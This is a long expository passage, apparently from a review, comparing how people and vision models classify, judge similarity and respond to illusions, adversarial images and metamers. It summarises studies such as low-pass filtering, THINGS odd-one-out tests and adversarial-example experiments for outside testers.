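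The best model and the best person did about equally well on three of the distortions, but the best model did far better on the other three, including the stickers. In earlier studies of this kind, people had clearly outperformed the machines.

κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models and different pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by strategies that people don't use, probably including clues in the background. This may be true, but κ is limited wherever a model is much more accurate than the people, so low values are partly a consequence of the models' success. A fairer test would compare the two at distortion strengths where they have similar accuracy.

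### What blurring the input revealed

In 2023 Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen, a model trained to generate pictures, classified them more like people do than any earlier model had. Its shape bias was 99%, and its error consistency with people (κ) was 0.31. They suggested that generative training might be responsible. If so, the result would have been a clue that human vision also works by generating what it expects to see.

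In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed a simpler difference. Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before processing it, which removes fine detail. To test whether this was enough to explain the result, they shrank or blurred the input to an ordinary classifier, a large version of CLIP, in the same way without retraining it.

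| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

CLIP overtook Imagen on κ without any generative training, so Imagen's advantage is no longer evidence for a generative account of human vision. The result doesn't rule out that generative training helps, because the experiment didn't test Imagen with full-size pictures. Blurring also raised κ for most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tried, but beyond a certain point more blur lowered it again.

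Their explanation is that people in these experiments also lack the fine detail. The optics of the eye blur the image slightly, and when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, people are less sensitive to its finest patterns. The blur that gave the highest κ was close to the one that best matched published measurements of human sensitivity at that exposure. A filter built directly from those measurements gave a κ of 0.365, nearly as high. This supports Firestone's argument that some apparent differences between people and machines come from unequal viewing conditions.

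Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to the human average of 72%, which by itself allows a higher κ. But matching human accuracy can't explain the whole gain, because Imagen's accuracy was about as close, at 71%, and its κ was only 0.31.

The shape-bias column may be the most useful one for an outside tester. The same network's shape bias rose from 60% to 96% with no change to its weights, so shape bias depends on the image the network receives as well as on its training. Many products resize images before processing them, and a change to that step could alter which cues the product uses. Tests should therefore include the resizing step and use the image sizes that the product will receive.

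### Silhouettes and the Gestalt battery

Those experiments mostly tested image classifiers. Athreya and Malladi's August 2026 tests of Gestalt grouping also cover recent commercial vision-language models. Gestalt grouping is how people organise parts into wholes, for example by seeing dots of the same colour as a group.

In the silhouette task, the observer chooses one of 16 names for a black shape. The human answers come from the 2018 texture study, in which each shape appeared for a fraction of a second. The ten people were right 71.9% of the time on the 80 silhouettes, and the average κ between pairs of them was 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate, four (the first four in the table) also reached this level of consistency.

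| | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 (with one another) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| SigLIP (trained on pictures and captions) | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

The other 30 models had a median κ of 78% of the human level. Accuracy predicted consistency poorly. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ. The limits that accuracy places on κ do not explain every low value either. Two observers with the accuracies of SigLIP and the average participant could reach a κ of about 0.66, so SigLIP's κ of 0.365 mostly reflects which silhouettes it missed.

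GPT-5.4 Pro exceeded the human level by 0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it by 0.007, so the count of four could easily have been different. Agreement between pairs of people varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812, and the "human level" is the average across that range. Athreya and Malladi reasonably describe the best result as parity with people.

Even so, the result differs from those of 2020, when κ between people and networks was close to zero on two kinds of image. Some systems can now be more accurate than people are at a glance and still make errors on roughly the same silhouettes. But a newer version isn't necessarily more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 had a κ of 0.329, compared with 0.589 for version 4.6, though part of that drop may be due to chance.

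A human-like result on one task doesn't carry over to others. In another task, models counted the colours of dots in scatterplots, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only 27.5% of the 40 plots. Earlier research suggests that people lose track somewhere between 6 and 12 colours, but no family of models had a similar limit. In the other two tasks, models picked the odd one out of three colours or three objects. Correlations between the models' rankings on the four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Using a model to predict how people will read a chart therefore requires evidence from that kind of chart.

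### Famous illusions

Visual illusions distinguish accurate answers from human-like ones, because the typical human answer is wrong. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size appear to differ in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A model that judges them equal is correct but doesn't share the human response. It may have compared the discs accurately, or it may have recognised a well-known picture and repeated the textbook answer.

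*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* tests whether vision-language models perceive a picture or recall the textbook answer about it. It changes the picture so that the textbook answer is wrong, for instance by making one disc actually larger. It covers 27 classic illusions and 15 models from 2025. Each question comes in two forms, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

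GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. The average of about 48% hides this difference. The 4.45% score is far below random guessing, so GPT-5 was giving systematically wrong answers on the altered pictures, as it would if it kept repeating the textbook answer.

Some of these errors could still come from weak vision, since the changes varied in size. On the control pictures, which leave out the surrounding circles or whatever else causes the illusion, GPT-5 fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. It therefore missed many changes even without a famous picture to recognise, though far fewer than on the illusions. The study divides the drop on the illusions by the drop on the controls, which gives 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97 for GPT-5, and treats values above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the picture.

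Memory of the illusion is a plausible explanation, but the controls also remove the surrounding circles, which might make the discs harder for a model to compare even if it had never seen the illusion. A tester could check this by replacing the circles with unfamiliar shapes that take up the same space. If the model reported the size difference there but not in the famous version, memory would be the better explanation.

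Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on the altered illusions depended on the size of the change, which suggests that it was using the picture to some extent. For the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, the ratio was only 0.13, which the study attributes to weak visual processing. That model also gave the same yes-or-no answer to both forms of the question for nearly half of the pictures, which makes many of its errors weak evidence about its vision.

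Asking both forms of a question reveals contradictions, but consistent answers don't prove that the model examined the picture carefully, because it could be recalling the textbook answer. Across the illusions, controls and pictures with added visual hints, GPT-5's two answers were compatible 92.32% of the time, but both were right only 61.24% of the time.

In 2026 a competition asked entrants to reduce such errors on seven kinds of illusion without retraining the models. One entry, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), processes the image and then gives the model a prompt, written for that type of illusion, to compare what is visible. An outside tester can diagnose errors in a similar way. If a model calls two unequal discs equal, the tester can crop out the surrounding circles and ask again. A correct answer would show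 that the model can detect a difference of that size and that the error comes from how it handles the full picture.

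## Judgements of similarity

A label shows which category an observer chose, but not how the observer relates that category to others. Two systems can both name a fox, a cat and a starfish correctly but disagree about which two are most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes this example. Most people say the odd one out is the starfish, the only one that isn't a mammal, whereas most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. Such differences matter when a system meets something it has no label for, because it will probably treat the new thing like whatever it finds most similar.

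### The odd-one-out task and THINGS

In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The third picture gives a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, milk may pair with the wine instead. Over many triplets, observers compare each object with others in many respects.

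The odd-one-out task needs only black-box access. A tester can send a vision-language model three numbered pictures and ask for the number of the odd one out, changing the order between trials in case position affects the answer. If the choices stay the same when the tester sends the names of the objects instead of the pictures, they may depend on stored information about the objects rather than on how the model processes the pictures.

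Most studies compare models with people using THINGS, a public collection of object pictures and human judgements. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object. These pictures can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. Using only one picture per object is a limitation because a red apple and a green one could lead to different choices.

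The questions have no official answers, so a model's accuracy is the share of human choices it predicts. Random guessing would score 33.3%. To find the noise ceiling, researchers had about 30 people judge each of 1,000 triplets and predicted each person's choice from the most common choice among the others. Avitan and Golan (2025) calculate in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that these predictions were right 67.8% of the time. A model that scores 60% is therefore about three quarters of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

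### From similarities to choices

To predict a choice, researchers give each pair in a triplet a similarity score and assume that the most similar pair usually stays together. The usual rule, called a softmax, turns the three scores into probabilities. If AB is the similarity between pictures a and b, and AC and BC are the other two similarities, then:

P(c is the odd one out) = exp(AB/T) / (exp(AB/T) + exp(AC/T) + exp(BC/T))

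T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Suppose AB is 2, AC is 1, BC is 0 and T is 1. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability that c is the odd one out is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. For b it is 0.24 and for a it is 0.09. The probability for c would be 0.87 if T were 0.5, and 0.51 if T were 2.

If people chose with these probabilities at T = 1, the noise ceiling for this triplet would be 67%. The ceiling for THINGS is an average over triplets where nearly everyone agrees and others where people are split.

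An outside tester can also use the rule in reverse to estimate differences in similarity from a system's choices. Dividing the probability for c by the probability for b cancels the denominator, and the natural logarithm of the result is (AB − AC)/T. If a system picks c 67 times in 100 repetitions and b 24 times, ln(67/24) is about 1, which implies that the system treats a as more similar to b than to c by about T. This doesn't work for a system that gives the same answer every time, because the tester can learn the order of the similarities from its choices but not the size of the differences.

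### The same choices for different reasons

A large set of choices can also suggest which properties an observer uses. Researchers give each object a list of scores, one per property or "dimension", and adjust the scores until they predict the choices. This process doesn't label the dimensions, so people name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each. The dimensions derived from human choices in THINGS include "red", "round" and "animal-related".

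In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) did this for people and for VGG-16, an image classifier. They simulated 20 million choices from VGG-16's internal representations, always keeping the most similar pair together. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similarities between objects correlated moderately between people and the network (*r* = 0.55), and a few of the best-matched dimensions reached correlations of 0.80.

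Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, judged whether each one was about meaning, such as "food", or appearance, such as "green". Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network relied more on appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also leaned towards appearance. CLIP did so less, perhaps because it learned from captions. The experts agreed on about 82% of the dimensions, and a separate language-based measure gave a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on their opinion.

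Dimensions with the same name could also differ. The animal dimension derived from people's choices consistently gave animals high scores, while the network's version gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to some cages and pieces of mesh. Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, which a tester who only counted matching choices would have missed.

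### How much can names explain?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which takes only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Each model's judgements produced 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but aren't identical to them. They also report a match with brain activity.

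A text-only model can't have learned these dimensions by looking at the objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained on text. Its representations predicted many of the choices that people had made from the THINGS pictures, though they stayed below the noise ceiling. Here, as in Du and colleagues' study, knowing what the objects are was enough to agree with people much of the time. A vision-language model could therefore do well on THINGS by recognising each object and then reasoning about its name. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models in Du and colleagues' study matched human choices better than the text-only ones. Pictures may have helped, but the models also differed in other ways.

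Similarity judgements can also depend on how the question is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarity estimates from lists of features, comparisons of three items at a time and direct ratings of pairs. The three methods gave more consistent results for people than for the language model. That model is now old, but the finding is a reason to test a newer system with more than one type of question before describing how it organises objects.

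### Tasks in which names help less

Rocks are a harder test of vision, because two pieces of the same type can look quite different. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to compare 360 photographs of 30 types of rock, rating the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to build an eight-dimensional map in which similar rocks lie close together, then rotated and stretched it to match a human map as closely as possible. For CLIP and ResNet-50, which don't give ratings, they used distances between internal representations. The table shows how well positions on four of the dimensions correlated with the human ones.

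| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue, despite the weak result, but hue counted for less in them than in the human map. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map two extra dimensions, for a total of ten, before matching it to the human one, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. With 360 rocks, two extra dimensions of random noise would hardly have raised the correlation.

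Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would classify 120 rocks. The GPT-4o map explained 89.5% of the variation in their answers, compared with 83.5% for the map built from human ratings. The human map was noisy because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4o's judgements are more human than people's. After the researchers added five more rated properties, the gap narrowed, with 92.8% for the GPT-4o map and 92.1% for the human map. They warn that a matching map doesn't show that the model and people rely on the same visual features.

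Naming what a picture shows doesn't help a model judge contrast or colourfulness when every picture shows the same scene. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, used ten scenes, each processed in seven ways. Twenty people and six vision-language models compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers correlated the models' rankings of the seven methods with the people's. For colourfulness, the correlation was 0.93 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B, but 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For contrast, it was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.54 for Claude. Small differences between these correlations mean little with only seven methods to rank, but no model did well on every attribute.

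Claude changed its answer across three repetitions in only 1.9% of the contrast comparisons, so a system can be very consistent without agreeing closely with people. GPT-5.2's overall preferences correlated best with people's, at 0.86, but they depended more on contrast, while people's depended more on colourfulness, so similar judgements could be based on different features, as with VGG-16.

An odd-one-out question can also have a correct answer. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, showed two views of one object and one view of another, and asked which picture showed the different object. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people averaged 0.78 and the best model, a version of DINOv2, scored 0.44. This test measures whether an observer can recognise a three-dimensional shape from a new angle, whereas THINGS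 measures which resemblances the observer considers important. The models were mostly image encoders, so the result doesn't show how well current commercial systems would do.

### Training models on human judgements

If a model organises objects differently from people, a developer can try to change it. In November 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind published a method for doing so, described by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Training large models directly on THINGS works badly, because they overfit its few pictures and lose earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

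1. They froze a vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it to predict the THINGS choices. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy, against a noise ceiling that they put at 66.67%.
2. The teacher judged millions of new triplets drawn from about a million ImageNet photographs. The team called the resulting dataset AligNet.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including how uncertain it was.

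To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of human judgements called Levels. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time before the training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Agreement among people was 62%. The students could exceed this because their target was the majority choice, which individual people often don't make. On finer distinctions within a category, the students scored 59% to 63%, below the 66% agreement among people.

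The training also changed how the student models grouped things. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after training it placed them near other animals. The students also improved at some ordinary vision tasks. When they had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

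### Does the training spoil the test?

If a model that has never seen human similarity judgements scores well on THINGS, its other training must have led it to choices similar to people's. A student's high score may show only that it learned what its teacher taught. Testing the student on new pictures rules out memorised answers, but a high score still doesn't show that it would have made similar choices without that teaching.

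Results on tasks outside the training are more informative. After the training, the students tended to be less certain on the Levels triplets that took people longer. On the broad-category triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The teacher had learned from people's uncertainty but not from their response times, so this is evidence that the training carried over to something new, but it doesn't establish that the students use the same cues as people. Cue-conflict images or error consistency would test that more directly, provided the developer hadn't trained on those too.

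THINGS is public, and an outside tester often can't find out whether a commercial system has trained on it. New triplets from the place where the system will work are safer. For example, a hospital could ask its radiologists and the system to pick the odd one out from each set of three of the hospital's scans.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that models with very different representations became much more alike after the training. This is useful if the aim is to make them more human-like, but it makes it harder to tell the models apart by their judgements.

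### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers face a similar problem when they adjust models only for a comparison. They often leave the network unchanged and fit a linear transformation, a grid of numbers that reweights and mixes the network's features, to best predict human choices. Avitan and Golan asked whether the model that predicts best after this fitting is the one most like the source of the choices.

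Nobody knows the true source of human choices, so the researchers simulated choices from known sources. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, then set each model's temperature so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's. In each simulation, one fitted model produced choices for new triplets. The researchers then fitted all 20 original models, including the source, from scratch to some of these choices and tested how well each predicted other choices involving pictures it hadn't been fitted on. The simulation counted as a success if the source predicted best.

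Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data, using each model as the source 30 times. Picking a model at random would identify the source 5% of the time. The best-fitting model was the source in less than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand triplets for fitting, less than half with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million.

More data probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the success rate had levelled off. The errors didn't come from differences in the number of adjustable features alone, since giving every model 500 features didn't help. Choices made by other models were repeatedly attributed to one version of CLIP. Models were harder to identify as the source when the fitting had changed their representations more. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidates, the success rate fell to about 70%.

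### Fit against identification

Fitting makes models better at predicting human choices but harder to tell apart. Without fitting, the 20 models predicted between 36.9% and 53.7% of the choices. With the most flexible fitting, they predicted between 50.7% and 59.6%, so the gap between the best and worst shrank by nearly half. The image classifier ViT-L/16 led the CLIP model by about six percentage points before fitting, but the two were practically level afterwards.

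Suppose a network's similarity scores depend 90% on colour and 10% on shape, while people's judgements depend 10% on colour and 90% on shape. Dividing the network's weight on colour by nine and multiplying its weight on shape by nine makes it match people exactly. This match shows that the network has information about shape, but a customer receives the original network, which still judges similarity mostly by colour.

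It is reasonable to allow some fitting, because people differ in how much weight they give to colour or shape, and a network may have the right features in the wrong proportions. A comparison without fitting would then underestimate what the network has in common with people. A researcher who wants to know whether a network contains the information behind human judgements can fit it, while a buyer who wants to know how a product will behave should score the product's answers without fitting.

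The simulations were also easier than real research in that the true source was always among the candidates. When the choices come from people, no candidate is an exact copy of the source, so even the best one may work quite differently. The results apply to one task and one set of models, and the exact success rates would change with others. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the candidates disagree and restricting the fitting.

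## Searching for images on which people and machines differ

Avitan and Golan suggested comparing models on pictures where the models disagree. Such pictures are rare among ordinary photographs, but a program can search for them or build them from scratch. It can also look for pictures that a person and a machine interpret differently.

### Why a chosen image tells more

Suppose models A and B each predict how often people will call a picture "stop sign". For an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, A predicts 95% and B predicts 94%. If a person answers "stop sign", the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01, so the answer is very weak evidence. For a picture chosen because the models disagree about it, A predicts 90% and B predicts 5%. The same answer now multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. It would take about 270 "stop sign" answers to ordinary photographs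 to shift the odds that far, since ln 18 / ln(0.95/0.94) ≈ 273.

The kind of picture a tester can search for depends on access.

| Kind of image | What the search looks for | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial stimulus | a picture that two models confidently label differently | scores from both models |
| Adversarial example | a change, often tiny, that makes a model misread a picture | gradients or scores, or only final answers if the tester builds the picture on another model |
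| Metamer | a different picture that produces the same numbers inside the network | internal representations and gradients |
| Minimal image | the smallest crop that an observer still recognises | scores from a model, or answers from many people |

A search program can use either gradients or scores to determine which edits are working. It gets much less information from final answers alone, because as long as the answer stays "stop sign", it has no way to measure whether its last edit brought the system any closer to a different answer.

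### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues built synthetic images, which they called controversial stimuli, to make two models respond differently. A simple way to build one is to pick two categories, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, and search for a picture that model A classifies as a 3 and model B classifies as a 7. The program can rate each candidate by the lower of two probabilities, the one A assigns to 3 and the one B assigns to 7. A picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 is rated 0.2, and one with 0.7 and 0.6 is rated 0.6, so the search moves towards pictures for which both probabilities are high.

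People then label the finished pictures. If most answer "3", that supports A as a model of human vision, and if most answer "7", that supports B. If they choose something else or disagree among themselves, that counts against both models. Reznik and colleagues got a similar result when their four classifiers predicted people's choices no better than chance on images built to make the classifiers disagree.

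Funke and colleagues explain that these images are useful because they are unlike the training data. Both models have learned to give the right answer to ordinary pictures, so their answers to those rarely differ. On an unfamiliar picture, each model has to extend what it learned, and comparing its answer with people's shows whether it does so in a similar way. However, the model that matches people better on unfamiliar pictures may not be the better model of how people read ordinary street scenes.

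The idea doesn't depend on neural networks. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Maximum Differentiation competition, a method from 2008 or earlier that builds pairs of stimuli on which competing models of perception disagree as much as possible.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known kind of adversarial example starts as a photograph that the model labels correctly. A program then searches for a small change that makes a wrong label more probable, usually keeping every pixel close to its original value so that people still see the same picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises an elephant but confidently labels the image a clock after such a change.

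Other adversarial images look odd to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected several kinds. Some were "fooling" images, patterns without any real object, such as a golden blob that a network labelled "bagel". Others had a patch of altered pixels in one corner, which made a network label an underground train a milk can. Still others showed three-dimensional models of objects, such as an orange with an altered surface that a network labelled a power drill from several angles.

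These images show that a network's answer can depend on patterns that people don't use to name the object. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such patterns are shortcuts that worked on the training data.

However, an adversarial example doesn't usually identify the cue the network relied on, because thousands of tiny changes spread over a photograph rarely form a pattern that anyone can name. Visible changes can be more informative. The altered pixels in the corner patches sometimes looked like a small object from the wrong category, which suggests that this object affected the network's classification more than the main one did.

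Zhou and Firestone point out that a slight rotation or rescaling usually undoes the tiny changes. If a sign were altered this way, the changes would therefore rarely still work when a car's camera photographed it. Zhou and Firestone expect visible patterns to be the more serious threat to a system in use.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

If people can predict what a network will call a strange image, they may have more in common with the network than its error suggests. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can do this in eight experiments with 1,800 recruits. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had named each picture and tried to guess its answer. In one version, they labelled the pictures themselves, and the results were similar.

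Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a participant and the network agreed (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020).

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
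| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Choose from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match labels to eight images that look like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess how the network misread an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The third row shows how much the choice of measure matters. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on one image out of 48, on average. Zhou and Firestone counted participants with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one match. Under this rule, random guessing would produce an agreement rate of about 45%. The actual participants averaged nearly five matches, but none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images.

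The agreement was also uneven. On 21 of the 48 images it was no better than chance, while the image labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were often making educated guesses from a colour or a curve. To test this, they offered participants four labels for each of ten of the images. When the three wrong labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For example, one image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the wrong labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

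The researchers chose those competing labels by eye to be tempting, so 28.5% isn't a typical rate of agreement. The result does show that the images rarely contained enough for a person to pick out the network's category, although the network had chosen it from 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new images that looked like static, and participants matched them to the networks' labels no better than chance. They also tested 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same confident answer. When the answer choices included tempting alternatives, two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Agreement among several networks is therefore poor evidence that a person would agree with them.

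These images were all visibly strange. Veerabadran and colleagues used photographs with changes so small that people tend to dismiss them as noise. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other blocks, they were asked about the other category, so choosing the sharper or cleaner picture each time couldn't give the right answer to both questions.

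When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people's choices matched the prediction from the networks' response 52% of the time. The choices of a network that had played no part in making the images matched it 85.3% of the time. Inattention accounts for some of the difference, because a participant who clicks at random will match the prediction half the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and appeared for every pair of categories.

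These results suggest that people register some very small changes, though only weakly, which qualifies Firestone's point that some alterations fool only machines because the human eye can't register them. Dujmović and colleagues add that the limits of human eyesight can't be the whole explanation, because networks also fail when a plainly visible property changes, such as an object's colour or pose.

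The three studies' findings are compatible. People and networks respond to some of the same features, but the networks give them far more weight. This overlap is too small to be useful to someone who has to rely on a machine. A supervisor who looked at the 48 fooling images and guessed the network's labels would be wrong about nine times in ten.

All three studies tested classifiers that choose from a fixed list. A vision-language model can answer that a picture shows only a pattern, so neither the human agreement nor the 85.3% can be assumed to hold for such a model without a new test. The omelette experiment would work well on a vision-language model because it needs only two pictures, a question and a final answer. An outside tester could make the pictures using an open model and send them to a commercial one.

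### Metamers

An adversarial example changes the model's answer but looks much the same to a person. A metamer can reveal the opposite, where the model responds as before but a person sees something else. The term comes from research on colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. Such pairs show which differences in light the eye does not register.

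Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the differences that networks discard. A network processes a picture in successive layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, called activations. Suppose a photograph *x* produces the activations *a*(*x*) at a chosen layer. The search looks for another picture, *x*′, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

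‖*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)‖ / ‖*a*(*x*)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the formula gives the mismatch as a fraction of the size of the original activations. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network. Since later layers receive only the chosen layer's output, a close match there also makes the later activations and the final answer match.

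If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognise the object in *x*′. Feather and colleagues asked participants to choose its category from 16 options. They didn't require the two pictures to look identical, because people can notice differences that don't matter for naming an object.

For all ten image networks in the main experiments, people easily recognised the metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. People's recognition fell at later layers and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the pictures looked like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as accurately as the originals. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

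Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause of the mismatch. Networks trained without category labels had it too. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers more recognisable to people. A network can therefore have a more human-like shape bias and still respond to an image that looks like noise to people as it does to a picture of a bear.

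Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples, made metamers more recognisable to people, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But people never recognised late-layer metamers as well as natural images. Among networks with adversarial training, those that resisted attacks better didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31), so a supplier's claim that a system is robust to attack is weak evidence that its vision is human-like. A network's score for predicting brain activity was also a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were, which supports the doubts of Bowers and colleagues about such benchmarks.

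Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too, so much of the mismatch must come from quirks of the individual network rather than from a way of processing images that all machines share.

People might have such quirks too, but nobody can check by the same method, because computing a person's metamers would require access to their brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system doesn't have to have these quirks, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. Their result does show this, but it doesn't establish how many quirks people have.

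### Three later searches

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) later changed the search to match several networks at once. Their program cycled through three or four networks, adjusting the picture for each one for a few steps at a time. This produced recognisable metamers even at 80% of the networks' depth with convolutional networks, which build up their view of a picture from small patches. It didn't do so with transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly. Transformers with adversarial training produced natural-looking pictures that still scored low on recognition.

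This fits the idea of individual quirks, because a picture built on several networks can't depend on the quirks of only one. Building pictures this way doesn't make any of the networks more human-like, since each still has its own unrecognisable metamers. The comparison also tested whether other networks, rather than people, recognised the pictures. Feather and colleagues had found that networks and people tend to recognise the same metamers, but those metamers were each built on a single network, and the relationship may be weaker for pictures built on several.

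Kamao and colleagues use people's answers to search for the smallest change to a photograph that a person notices. Their program changes the photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained network. After each change, a person tries to tell the new picture from the original, and the answer determines the size of the next change. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than from its late layers, so Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layers match human vision less well.

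This is compatible with the finding that early-layer metamers are easy to recognise, because the tasks differ. A person can name the bear in a picture without noticing everything that has changed. The comparison between layers is less certain than the finding about noise-like metamers, because it depends on putting changes to very different features on a common scale.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents the third approach, Stretch-and-Squeeze, which works without gradients. It searches for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference picture but get nearly the same score for the reference picture's category. An image generator makes each picture from a list of 4,096 numbers, and the program keeps adjusting the lists that work best. If the program measures difference in pixels, the tester needs only the system's scores. The method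 can also measure difference at a hidden layer, but the tester then has to be able to read at least part of that layer.

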